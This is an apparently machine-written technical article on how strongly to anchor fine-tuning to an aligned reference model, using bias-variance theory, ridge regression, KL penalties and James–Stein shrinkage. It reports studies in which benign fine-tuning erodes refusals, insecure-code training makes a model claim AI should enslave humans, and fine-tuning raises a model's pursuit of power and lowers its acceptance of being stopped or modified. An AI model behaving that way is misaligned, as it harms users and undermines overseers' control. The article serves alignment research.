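# How strongly to anchor fine-tuning to an aligned reference model

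## Why fine-tuning can change an aligned model's values, and what anchoring means

Anchoring is any method that keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself while it learns something new. Developers use it to preserve properties of the earlier version, such as refusing to help with crimes or accepting correction from its operators. Further training on an unrelated task can damage those properties, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Anchoring limits the damage, but it also limits what the model can learn. It is similar to shrinkage in statistics, which moves an estimate based on data part of the way toward a value chosen beforehand.

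### Aligned models and further training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and even a small modern model has several billion of them. Developers first train the network to predict enormous quantities of text, which gives it most of its knowledge but no consistent way of responding to people. They then train it on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This later training produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and mostly behaves as its developers intended, including refusing some requests.

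Many users then train the aligned model again, on medical questions or company documents or code. This is downstream adaptation, and the aligned model from which it starts is the reference model. In supervised fine-tuning the user supplies prompts x with answers y, and training adjusts the weights θ to make those answers more probable. The quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −E[log p(y | x)],

where p is the model's probability for the answer and E is an average over the training examples. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward r, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard objective for language models, which already contains an anchor: training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the outputs have moved from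 those of the reference model. The supervised objective has no such term.

Many users fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of changing all the weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, adapters of rank 16 have about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is at most a loose anchor, because it restricts the form of the change to W but doesn't directly restrict its size.

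### Harmless data, weaker safety

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets can degrade a model's safety, though less than malicious data does. In later measurements, the loss of safety ranged from negligible to nearly total.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a result near the top of that range in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. Training took only 25 updates (five passes in batches of 20). The model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark before training and 75.4% afterwards. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell much less, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the unsafe share was 2.4% after 100 examples and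 44.8% after 5,000, so the adapter delayed the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA separately on each of twelve ordinary datasets. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 22%, but it varied widely by dataset. It was 9% after training on news classification and 41% after training on a general instruction set. On four tasks where they also trained all the weights, LoRA led to a higher rate of harmful answers than full fine-tuning (21.8% against 14.6% on average), the reverse of what Guo and colleagues saw.

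These percentages depend heavily on the recipe. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, 2026) trained the same Llama-3 model on the same news-classification dataset, using different settings and test prompts, and got a harmful-answer rate of 65% where Aliev and colleagues got 9%. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026) tracked task accuracy alongside safety over five passes, since users normally keep the version that does the task best. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and then fell, and both of their 8-billion-parameter models finished about where they had started. They also found that the automatic judge labelled meaningless one-letter replies as unsafe. Benign fine-tuning can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, but a careful user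 shouldn't assume a collapse on the scale of 75%.

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety because the supervised objective measures only how well the model fits the task examples. It doesn't penalize an update that makes refusals less probable while making the task answers more probable. This doesn't explain why the damage is common. A model's weights can move in billions of directions, and safety seems to depend on rather few of them, so we would expect an update for an unrelated task to barely move the weights in those directions.

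Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the first update may well miss the sensitive directions, but later ones can still move the weights along them. The slope of the task objective changes as the weights move, and this curvature can bend the path of training into the sensitive directions. Where this happens, displacement in those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. Harm grows with the square of the displacement, so in early training it grows at least as fast as t⁴. This is a theorem about models that satisfy the paper's conditions, and how often real fine-tuning runs satisfy them is an empirical question.

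Guo and colleagues examined the internal signals of a model that had received extra training in refusal. After benign fine-tuning, the signal for refusing was still there, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it near the output. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero. Choosing harmless-looking data more carefully is evidently not enough, because the ordinary Llama model still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety.

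### Values and refusals

Nearly all of these figures measure refusals or harmful answers, which are only a small part of what people mean by a model's values. Those values also include honesty, concern for the user, and whether the model seeks more access or influence than its task needs. Value drift is a change, relative to the reference model, in behaviour that expresses these values. Researchers measure it mostly on prompts outside the new task.

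Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Training on secure code had no similar effect.

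The insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with such requests did comply, but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models are more worrying, yet they would have passed a refusal test.

What does *harmless* training do to values in this wider sense? The evidence is thinner, and some of it is reassuring. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on either correct or subtly harmful medical advice. He then scored its self-interest, its acceptance of human oversight and its refusals separately, with reasoning switched on:

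| Share of aligned answers | Before fine-tuning | After correct advice | After harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines needless resources or power | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Accepts being stopped or modified | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |

Training on correct advice barely changed the scores in the first two rows. The fall in refusals is larger, but with only 35 questions it is within the noise. Training on harmful advice clearly raised self-interest, but most of the change appeared only with reasoning switched off. In that setting, the model trained on harmful advice scored 43 percentage points below the one trained on correct advice. A test in the default setting, with reasoning on, can therefore greatly understate the drift.

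Fine-tuning can change the political opinions a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. They fine-tuned models before any alignment training. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points. Training it on Alpaca instead raised the probability of supportive answers by 15 points, even though Alpaca is meant to teach instruction-following.

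In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from models they had already trained to favour one US party's opinions to varying degrees. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed opinions brought every model to near neutrality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and scores them relative to a reference model, left the models close to where they began. The reference model may partly explain this, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. Because the training data were themselves opinions, the result shows how easily supervised training overwrites a value that the data address directly, but it is weaker evidence about training on unrelated data such as maths problems.

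### Where to hold a model

The most direct way to anchor a model is through its weights. During training, a developer can add a penalty such as λ‖θ − θ₀‖², which grows with the squared distance between the model's weights θ and the reference weights θ₀. After training, a developer can average the two sets of weights.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network's layers compute as they process a text. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called LDIFS, which runs the same text through the fine-tuned model and the reference model and penalises the squared distance between their activations at every fifth layer. The weights can then change freely as long as these activations stay similar.

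The last option is to anchor the model's output probabilities, which are the closest to its behaviour. The penalty compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and reference models give to the same answers, regardless of how each network computes them.

Peng and colleagues argue that constraining only the weights or only the activations is not enough. A layer's output can shift because its own weights changed or because its incoming activations did. Matching activations on a fixed set of prompts still lets the weights change in ways that cause misbehavior on other prompts. The general argument against constraining only the weights is weaker, since a network with unchanged weights computes the same activations for the same prompt. But it does apply when the constraint is loose or covers only some layers or directions, as is usual in practice. In their experiments, combining the two constraints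 gave lower harmful-answer rates than either one alone.

For outputs the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL puts the reference model first, so it averages over that model's answers, while reverse KL averages over the adapted model's answers.

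Take a harmful prompt with two possible answers, refusing and complying. The reference model refuses with probability 0.99, and after fine-tuning the adapted model refuses with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms,

- forward KL = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64
- reverse KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

Reverse KL is larger because the adapted model now puts half its probability on an answer the reference model almost never gave. If the reference model had given that answer with probability 0.5 and the adapted model with probability 0.99, the two values would swap. Forward KL is therefore larger when a model stops giving a response it used to give, and reverse KL is larger when it starts giving one it almost never gave.

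It also matters which prompts are used to measure the KL. Kaczér and colleagues compute their KL penalty on the fine-tuning data. Springer and colleagues show that, if the reference model is already ideal, the loss of alignment equals the forward KL on *alignment* prompts. These two measurements can differ, because a model can stay close to its reference on algebra questions while moving far from it on requests for weapons.

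### How hard to pull

If anchoring is too weak, the model's values drift, but if it is too strong, the model doesn't learn the task. Kaczér and colleagues point out that a KL penalty resists all kinds of change equally, so it can block a new skill that requires unfamiliar outputs just as it blocks a new vice. This is called uniform anchoring. Selective anchoring resists only changes thought to affect values, so someone must be able to identify those changes.

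The strength of the pull goes by several symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Stronger pull |
|---|---|---|
| w | Shrinkage weight: the fraction of the way back to the reference, from 0 (no anchoring) to 1 (the reference unchanged) | larger w |
| α | Interpolation coefficient: the fraction of the fine-tuning update kept in weight averaging, equal to 1 − w | smaller α |
| λ | Multiplier on a parameter penalty, or on any distance penalty in supervised training | larger λ |
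| β | Multiplier on the KL penalty in reinforcement learning | larger β |

With α = 0.7, for example, a developer keeps 70% of the change in the weights, and w is 0.3. The penalty coefficients have no such fixed scale. The effect of λ depends on the size of the task loss and on the distance it multiplies, so a λ of 0.1 may have little effect on one task and severely limit learning on another.

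## What bias-variance theory says about shrinking toward a prior estimate

Fine-tuning estimates a model's weights from a limited set of examples, and another set of the same size would have led to somewhat different weights. Statisticians divide the expected error of such an estimate into variance, which comes from the particular examples sampled, and bias, which would remain even after averaging the estimates from many samples. Shrinking the weights toward those of the reference model lowers the variance and usually adds some bias. Theory gives the exact amount of shrinkage that minimizes the total error for simple models, but is a rough guide for neural networks.

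### One unknown number

Suppose someone wants to estimate a single number θ*. The data give an estimate x, which is right on average but has sampling variance v. There is also a reference value θ₀, chosen before seeing the data, which misses the truth by d = θ₀ − θ*. Shrinkage with weight w gives the estimate

wθ₀ + (1 − w)x,

and its error is wd + (1 − w)(x − θ*). Now square the error and average over samples. The cross term vanishes because x − θ* averages zero, which leaves

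expected squared error = w²d² + (1 − w)²v.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The slope with respect to w is 2wd² − 2(1 − w)v, which is zero at

w = v / (v + d²).

At that point the error is vd²/(v + d²). Three cases show how it behaves:

| Variance v | Gap d | Best w | Error at best w | Error of the data alone | Error of the reference alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
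| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bottom row has the same reference as the middle row but four times the data, which cuts the variance to a quarter and lowers the best pull from 0.8 to 0.5.

Even the poor reference in the top row helps a little. At w = 0 the error has slope −2v, so a slight pull reduces variance roughly in proportion to w, while the squared bias it adds grows only with w². Using the reference beats using the data alone until w reaches twice its best value. In the top row that limit is 0.4, and a pull of 0.8 would give an error of 2.6, much worse than ignoring the reference. The opposite mistake, using 0.2 in the middle row, gives 0.65, which still beats the data alone. In general, a wrong w adds (v + d²) times the squared difference between w and its best value, so the same misjudgement adds more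 error when the reference is farther from the truth.

The reference acts like m = σ²/d² extra observations, where σ² is the noise variance of each real observation. With n real observations, v = σ²/n, and the best weight on the reference is m/(m + n). If σ² = 1 and d = 0.5, then m = 4, so the reference gets a weight of 4/5 against one real observation and 1/2 against four. *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* (2021) gives this comparison a formal basis by showing that, in linear regression, fine-tuning an old model gives an estimator of the same form as pooling the old data with the new.

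### Ridge regression centred on the reference

Linear regression predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. Ordinary ridge regression adds a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. Van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, pull them toward an earlier estimate instead, by minimising

‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Each row of X holds the inputs of one example, and y holds the observed outputs. The solution is

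θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + λθ₀),

where I is the identity matrix. The same answer comes from computing the reference model's residuals, y − Xθ₀, and fitting an ordinary ridge regression to them. The procedure therefore learns a correction to the reference and penalises the size of the correction. The weights themselves may well grow. As *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) notes, a target further from zero than the unpenalised estimate moves the weights outward, and "shrinkage" then describes only the variance.

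To see how hard the penalty pulls, rotate the coordinates to line up with the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Along each of these directions, XᵀX simply multiplies by a number s, which is the sum over the examples of the squared input in that direction. It measures how much information the data hold there. The matrix formula then splits into separate one-parameter problems:

estimate = s/(s + λ) × (data alone) + λ/(s + λ) × (reference).

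So w = λ/(s + λ), and a single λ produces a different w in each direction. With λ = 4, a direction with s = 396 has w = 0.01, so the estimate follows the data almost completely there. A direction with s = 1 has w = 0.8. Where s = 0, the data contain no information and the estimate stays at the reference.

This gives some hope that anchoring an aligned model will work. In a fine-tuning run on algebra, s should be large in the directions that matter for algebra and small in those that matter for refusals. A modest λ would then barely slow the learning of algebra while keeping refusals nearly unchanged. The variance of the unanchored estimate in a direction is σ²/s, so chance moves the weights most where the data are least informative. If this picture is right, some accidental value drift is just estimation noise. But when the task data do carry information about a value, as the evenly mixed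 political opinions did in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, s is large in the directions that matter for that value, and the estimate mostly follows the data despite the anchor.

What is the best λ? Put v = σ²/s into the one-parameter formula:

w = (σ²/s) / (σ²/s + d²) = (σ²/d²) / (s + σ²/d²).

This equals λ/(s + λ) when λ = σ²/d², the noise variance divided by the squared gap. This λ doesn't depend on the information s, so it can stay fixed as more data raise s and weaken the pull. Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, prove a version of this for a source and a target task. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and true weights that differ between the tasks by a known rotation plus random noise. The expected error is a sum over directions of the same two terms, squared bias and variance, and the best penalty is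 the noise variance divided by the expected squared gap.

The rule holds for a loss *summed* over the examples. Software for training neural networks usually averages the loss, which divides the task loss by n and changes the best λ to σ²/(nd²). If a developer gathers ten times as much data and leaves λ unchanged on an averaged loss, w stays the same when it should fall, and λ is then ten times too large.

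In the analysis by Dar and colleagues, the expected square of the gap d is the real difference between the two tasks plus the source model's own estimation error. The pull toward a reference should therefore be weak if it was trained on too little or too noisy data, even if the task was exactly right. If the source model was fitted by plain least squares with about as many weights as examples, its expected error is infinite, and any pull toward it ruins the target estimate. Outside this case, and with each penalty at its best strength, shrinking toward the reference is better than shrinking toward zero exactly when the reference is closer to the truth in expected squared distance.

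Some positive λ always improves the estimate, at least in principle. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) restates the theorem that Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proved in 1970, that for some λ > 0 ridge regression has a smaller mean squared error than the maximum-likelihood estimate. The theorem also covers shrinkage toward any fixed reference, because ridge regression can be applied to the residuals left after subtracting the reference's predictions. But it doesn't identify which λ to use, and too large a value makes the estimate worse than no shrinkage.

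Using the same λ in every direction is right only if the expected squared gap is also the same in every direction. Otherwise, each direction should have its own penalty, equal to σ² divided by the expected squared gap in that direction. This is the statistical argument for selective anchoring. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes this form of generalised ridge regression for the case where the reference is zero.

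### The penalty as a prior belief

A quadratic penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before seeing the data, a developer believes each true weight is normally distributed around its reference value with variance ω². With normal noise of variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

−log(posterior probability of θ) = ‖y − Xθ‖²/2σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2ω² + constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the centred ridge objective with λ = σ²/ω². The ridge solution is therefore the most probable set of weights under this belief. It is also the posterior mean, because the posterior is normal. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) states the same equivalence.

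The prior variance ω² replaces the d² of the earlier formula, where d was one fixed but unknown distance. ω² is the average squared distance the developer expects beforehand. A developer who chooses λ = 4 when σ² = 1 expects that the task will typically require each weight to move by about 0.5. For a language model, the supervised loss is already a negative log-probability, so it includes the noise variance, which doesn't appear separately. The coefficient on ‖θ − θ₀‖² is then 1/(2ω²) for a summed loss and 1/(2nω²) for the averaged objective in the previous section.

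This prior is a belief about where the best weights *for the new task* lie, not a judgement that the reference model's values are good. A developer may be sure that a task needs large changes, which argues for a small λ, and still want the model's honesty to stay exactly as it is. In the formulas so far, a loss of honesty adds to the error only if it makes the task predictions worse.

Bayesian updating also works in sequence, with the posterior from one dataset serving as the prior for the next. Van Wieringen and Binder apply this to a series of datasets, centring the penalty on the newest estimate each time. If every dataset is equally informative in every direction and λ stays fixed, the first reference keeps a weight of wᵗ after t rounds. With w = 0.8, that is about 11% after ten rounds, even though each round looks strongly anchored on its own.

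### When the data can set the pull

The formula w = v/(v + d²) is hard to apply because it requires the distance d from the reference to the truth, and the analyst doesn't know the truth. There is no good way around this when estimating one number, but Charles Stein and Willard James found that when estimating many, the data contain enough information about the distance to make shrinkage safe in a specific sense.

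Efron (2013), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, sets out the result for N unknown means, each measured once with noise variance 1. The raw measurements z₁, …, z_N have a total expected squared error of N. The James–Stein estimator multiplies every one of them by

1 − (N − 2)/S, where S = z₁² + … + z_N².

Here the reference is zero and w is (N − 2)/S. The same formula works for any other reference fixed in advance, with each z measured from that point. In the one-parameter formula, the denominator of the best w is v + d². S is a noisy estimate of that quantity summed over all the coordinates, because v is 1 here and each squared measurement averages 1 + d². If the reference is badly wrong, S is large, so w is small and the estimate moves little toward the reference.

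James and Stein proved in 1961 that for N ≥ 3 this estimator has a smaller total expected squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The reduction is the expected value of (N − 2)²/S. With one or two unknowns, no estimator can improve on the raw measurements for all true values. If the analyst shrinks toward the average of the measurements, the guarantee holds only with at least four unknowns. Having to estimate the typical gap adds little error. With ten unknowns and a typical squared gap equal to the noise variance, the average error is only 20% higher than if the analyst had known the typical gap in advance.

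Shrinkage can greatly reduce error. Efron's best-known example uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season. He shrinks them toward the group average of 0.265 and uses the results to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. The total squared error is 28% of the error from using the raw averages.

But the guarantee covers only the total error. In a simulation, Efron took ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over 1,000 runs, James–Stein shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for each of the first nine values but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth, because the amount of shrinkage that suited the other nine was too much for it.

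In anchoring, the new skill may well be the exception. Fine-tuning is supposed to change a few aspects of a model a lot and leave the rest alone, and a single w chosen to minimise the total error adds the most bias where the largest change is needed. The total also counts an error in a coordinate that affects honesty the same as an equal error in one that affects punctuation.

Efron describes a compromise that follows James–Stein but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from its raw value. For the batter Roberto Clemente, who started the season at 0.400 and then hit 0.346, James–Stein predicts 0.294. Capping the change at one standard error gives 0.334. In the baseball data, the cap loses only about 10% of James–Stein's overall advantage.

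### When the reference is itself a trained model

So far we have treated the reference as fixed. But an aligned model is the product of earlier training, and recent theory addresses how that training affects shrinkage toward it.

In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026) study a procedure that fits a ridge regression to source data, then fits the target data with a penalty centred on the source estimate. The second step has no access to the source data, much as a company fine-tuning an open model lacks the original training set. The researchers derive how fast the target error falls as both datasets grow.

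Its assumptions are strong. The two tasks share exactly the same true weights and differ only in their inputs. The inputs vary along the same directions in both tasks, and their variance in the k-th direction falls as k⁻ᵃ for the source and k⁻ᵇ for the target. When b > a + 1, the target inputs are so concentrated in a few directions that the target data hold little information about the rest, which the source data cover better. In this case, if the source dataset is smaller than the target dataset, but not too much smaller, the two-step procedure achieves the best rate that any method could guarantee with both datasets. That rate is strictly faster than either dataset allows alone.

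With the settings of their main simulation (a = 2, b = 6), and a source dataset that grows as n^0.8 when the target dataset has n examples, the formulas imply the following:

| Data used | Error falls as | Effect of ten times the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | n^−0.80 | error divided by 6.3 |
| Target only | n^−0.88 | error divided by 7.6 |
| Target, pulled toward the source estimate | n^−0.95 | error divided by 8.9 |

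Strictly, the proof concerns a formula that approximates the true error, but the simulated errors followed it closely.

In this example the best target penalty grows as n^0.7. This doesn't contradict the rule that λ stays constant as data accumulate, because the source data are growing too. The added source data bring the reference closer to the truth, which raises σ²/d². Applying σ²/d² to the weakest direction that the target data can still improve gives the same power, n^0.7.

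Shabanzadeh and colleagues also find that the best penalty for training the *source* model depends only on the source data. One reference could then serve many downstream tasks, with only the strength of the pull toward it adjusted for each. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that the best source penalty for the source task is almost never the best one for transfer.

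His argument is geometric. Call the true source weights θ_S and the true target weights θ_T, and define their alignment as

ρ = ⟨θ_S, θ_T⟩ / ‖θ_S‖².

The component of the target weights along the source weights θ_S is ρθ_S. If ρ = 0.8, the most useful starting point along that line is 80% of the source weights, but training tuned for the source task is meant to estimate them at full scale. A stronger penalty in source training shrinks the estimate toward the more useful scale. When ρ is above 1, the source weights are too small for the target, and a weaker penalty is better. The best penalty for transfer equals the best penalty for the source task only when ρ = 1. In simulations with 500 weights, 250 source examples and 50 target examples, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best one for the source task at ρ = 0.8, and about 0.7 times at ρ = 1.2.

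That removes most of the conflict, because Shabanzadeh and colleagues assume identical true weights, which means ρ = 1. They also study rates of improvement, which a constant factor such as 1.6 doesn't change. The disagreement is about whether the tasks have the same true weights. For an aligned model and a new task they presumably don't, so Hedges's assumption is more realistic on this point. His theorem is otherwise narrower, because it covers only inputs with equal variance in every direction and models with more weights than examples.

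But a developer who anchors to preserve the reference model's values can't simply act on this result, because Hedges counts only errors on the target task. The smaller source model he recommends is worse at the source task. If that task was alignment, a reference that is a better starting point for the new task would be less aligned.

Two related papers also find that a faithful or well-fitted source is not always the best thing to transfer. Li, Sen and Adlam (2024), in *Understanding Optimal Feature Transfer via a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Analysis*, show that when data for a task is scarce, a representation chosen to minimise downstream error can work better than even the true features the task shares with related tasks. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, examine source models that have more weights than training examples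 and fit those examples perfectly. On average, such a model's weights are the true weights multiplied by the ratio of examples to weights, so a model with twice as many weights as examples has weights half their true size. Multiplying by the inverse ratio removes this bias but amplifies the noise, which Boharon and Dar reduce by pulling toward several pretrained models at once.

### From regression to neural networks

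Close to the reference, the loss of a neural network is approximately quadratic in the weights, like the loss in linear regression. For fine-tuning runs that end near the reference, λ/(s + λ) therefore describes the pull reasonably well, where s is now half the curvature of the summed task loss in a given direction. Over longer distances the curvature changes, and training can start moving the weights in directions that looked irrelevant at the start, as in the theorem of Springer and colleagues. This doesn't happen in a linear model, where gradient descent never moves the weights along a direction if the data hold no information about it.

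A network's weights also have no single true value, because many different settings compute exactly the same function. For example, the units within a layer can be reordered without changing the output. The distance d from the reference to the best weights is therefore not well defined, which weakens any attempt to compute λ from σ²/d². Two models can also be far apart in weights and behave identically, so the James–Stein guarantee, which concerns squared error in the estimated quantities, does not directly apply to a model's behaviour.

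The starting point also matters when training neural networks, unlike in linear regression with a centred penalty, where training reaches the same solution from anywhere. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) discusses an earlier experiment on image networks that penalised distance from the pretrained weights but started training from random ones. The results resembled learning from scratch. The paper's own experiments used a method called L2-SP, which starts from the pretrained weights and penalises distance from them. This consistently improved on standard fine-tuning.

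Ridge regression takes its inputs as given, but networks also learn features, which are internal representations of their inputs. *Features are fate* (2024) analyses linear networks with several layers, which learn features but are still simple enough to solve. After training on a source task, the network's features can express only multiples of the source function. Freezing them and retraining the last layer leaves an error proportional to sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the source and target functions. At 30 degrees, the error is a quarter of the target's squared length, and no amount of target data removes it. In centred ridge regression with a fixed λ, enough data eventually corrects for any error in the reference. Completely fixing part of a network can therefore cause lasting error that a penalty of finite strength would not.

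The experiments on real networks support the direction of the theory's predictions more than their size. Hedges trained small networks on three standard datasets, two of images and one of newsgroup posts. In all three, the best weight decay (a pull toward zero during training) was stronger for transfer than for the source task. The ratio was about 1,000 for handwritten digits, 10 for photographs and 100 for text, compared with 1.6 in the linear simulation. On both image datasets, the best value for transfer was the largest he tried, so the true optimum may be higher. Fine-tuning used ordinary weight decay, with no penalty on distance from the source model.

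Shabanzadeh and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 small on educational web pages and then on Python code. With a fixed amount of web text, the pretrained model had a clear advantage over one trained only on Python when Python data were scarce, and the Python-only model gradually closed the gap as the Python data grew. The formula w = m/(m + n) predicts this pattern, since a fixed reference is worth a fixed number of observations. The advantage in the rate of improvement also weakened when training made several passes over the Python data instead of one. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted Python, so it tests the theory's account of learning a task but does not show what happened to anything else the pretrained model had learned.

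## Choosing one strength for two goals: learning the task and keeping the values

Task error does not count value drift, so the strength that minimises it can be far too weak to protect a model's values. Choosing a strength for both goals requires a second term:

total loss = squared task error + m × squared value drift.

The weight m is the amount of squared task error the developer would accept to avoid one unit of squared value drift. (In the previous section m stood for a number of extra observations. From here on it is this weight.)

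### A model with two coordinates

The following illustrative model uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It has two adjustable weights, a task coordinate and a value coordinate, both zero in the reference. The task coordinate must move by D = 2 for the model to do the new task well. The value coordinate should stay at zero, but the training data push it by u = 1. Both estimates have variance v = 0.25, and m = 4.

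If the developer applies the same shrinkage weight w to both coordinates, then

- squared task error = w²D² + (1 − w)²v = 4w² + 0.25(1 − w)²
- squared value drift = (1 − w)²(u² + v) = 1.25(1 − w)²
- total loss = 4w² + 5.25(1 − w)².

| Anchoring | w on task | w on value | Task error | Value drift | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| Shared, best for the task alone | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 4.66 |
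| Reference unchanged | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shared, best for both goals | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.34 | 0.23 | 2.27 |
| Separate strengths | 0.06 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

Tuning on task error alone gives a w of 0.06, which leaves 89% of the squared drift. The best shared pull is much stronger, but with it the model makes only 43% of the movement the task needs, and its value coordinate still moves by 43% of the push. Setting the strength separately for each coordinate removes the conflict.

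More data would not help much. With unlimited data the variance is zero, but the best shared pull still has a loss of 2, because the push on the value coordinate is a systematic effect of the data, not sampling noise. The best w for the task alone falls to zero.

### The choice of m

No amount of task data can determine m, because m measures how much the developer cares about one kind of failure compared with another. In the example, the best shared w is 0.27 for m = 1, 0.57 for m = 4 and 0.86 for m = 20. When m is above 3, even leaving the reference model unchanged is better than fine-tuning without an anchor. Two developers with the same model and data could reasonably choose different strengths, for instance if one is building a spelling checker and the other an agent with access to bank accounts.

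A limit on drift may be easier to explain to a colleague than a penalty, but it still implies a judgement about how much task performance to give up for less drift. For example, a developer who allows a squared drift of at most 0.1 needs a w of about 0.72, which is the best shared pull for someone with m ≈ 8.

A similar trade-off appears when developers mix examples of aligned behaviour into the training data. *Selective Generalization* reports that the model overfitted to these examples at the expense of alignment more generally. Weighting the examples heavily enough to prevent misalignment lowered task performance.

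### Predictions for experiments

The cost of a shared pull depends heavily on how far the task coordinate has to move. Changing only D gives:

| Movement the task needs (D) | Best shared w | Value drift at that w | Loss, shared | Loss, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 2.27 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 3.95 | 0.25 |

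Uniform anchoring should therefore do little harm on tasks the reference model can nearly do already, such as answering familiar questions in a new format, and much more on tasks that need large changes. The best single anchoring strength is also lower for those harder tasks, so the model loses some protection of its values as well as some learning. Testing an anchor only on easy tasks will make it look better than it is.

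Selective anchoring should do better than uniform anchoring, and by a wider margin on demanding tasks. This prediction assumes that the value coordinate can be held fixed without also fixing the task coordinate.

### When task and value directions overlap

Suppose the developer can set separate strengths, but only along two axes at an angle to the true task and value directions. Each axis then contains some of both. To rule out lucky cancellations, let the data push the value up or down with equal probability. With the original numbers and the best pair of strengths for each angle, the losses are:

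| Angle between the developer's axes and the true ones | Loss with separate strengths | Advantage over the best shared pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.24 | 2.03 |
| 15° | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| 30° | 1.98 | 0.29 |
| 45° | 2.27 | 0 |

An error of 15° in the axes removes 40% of selective anchoring's advantage over uniform anchoring. At 45°, each axis is half task and half value, so the best strength is the same for both and selective anchoring becomes uniform.

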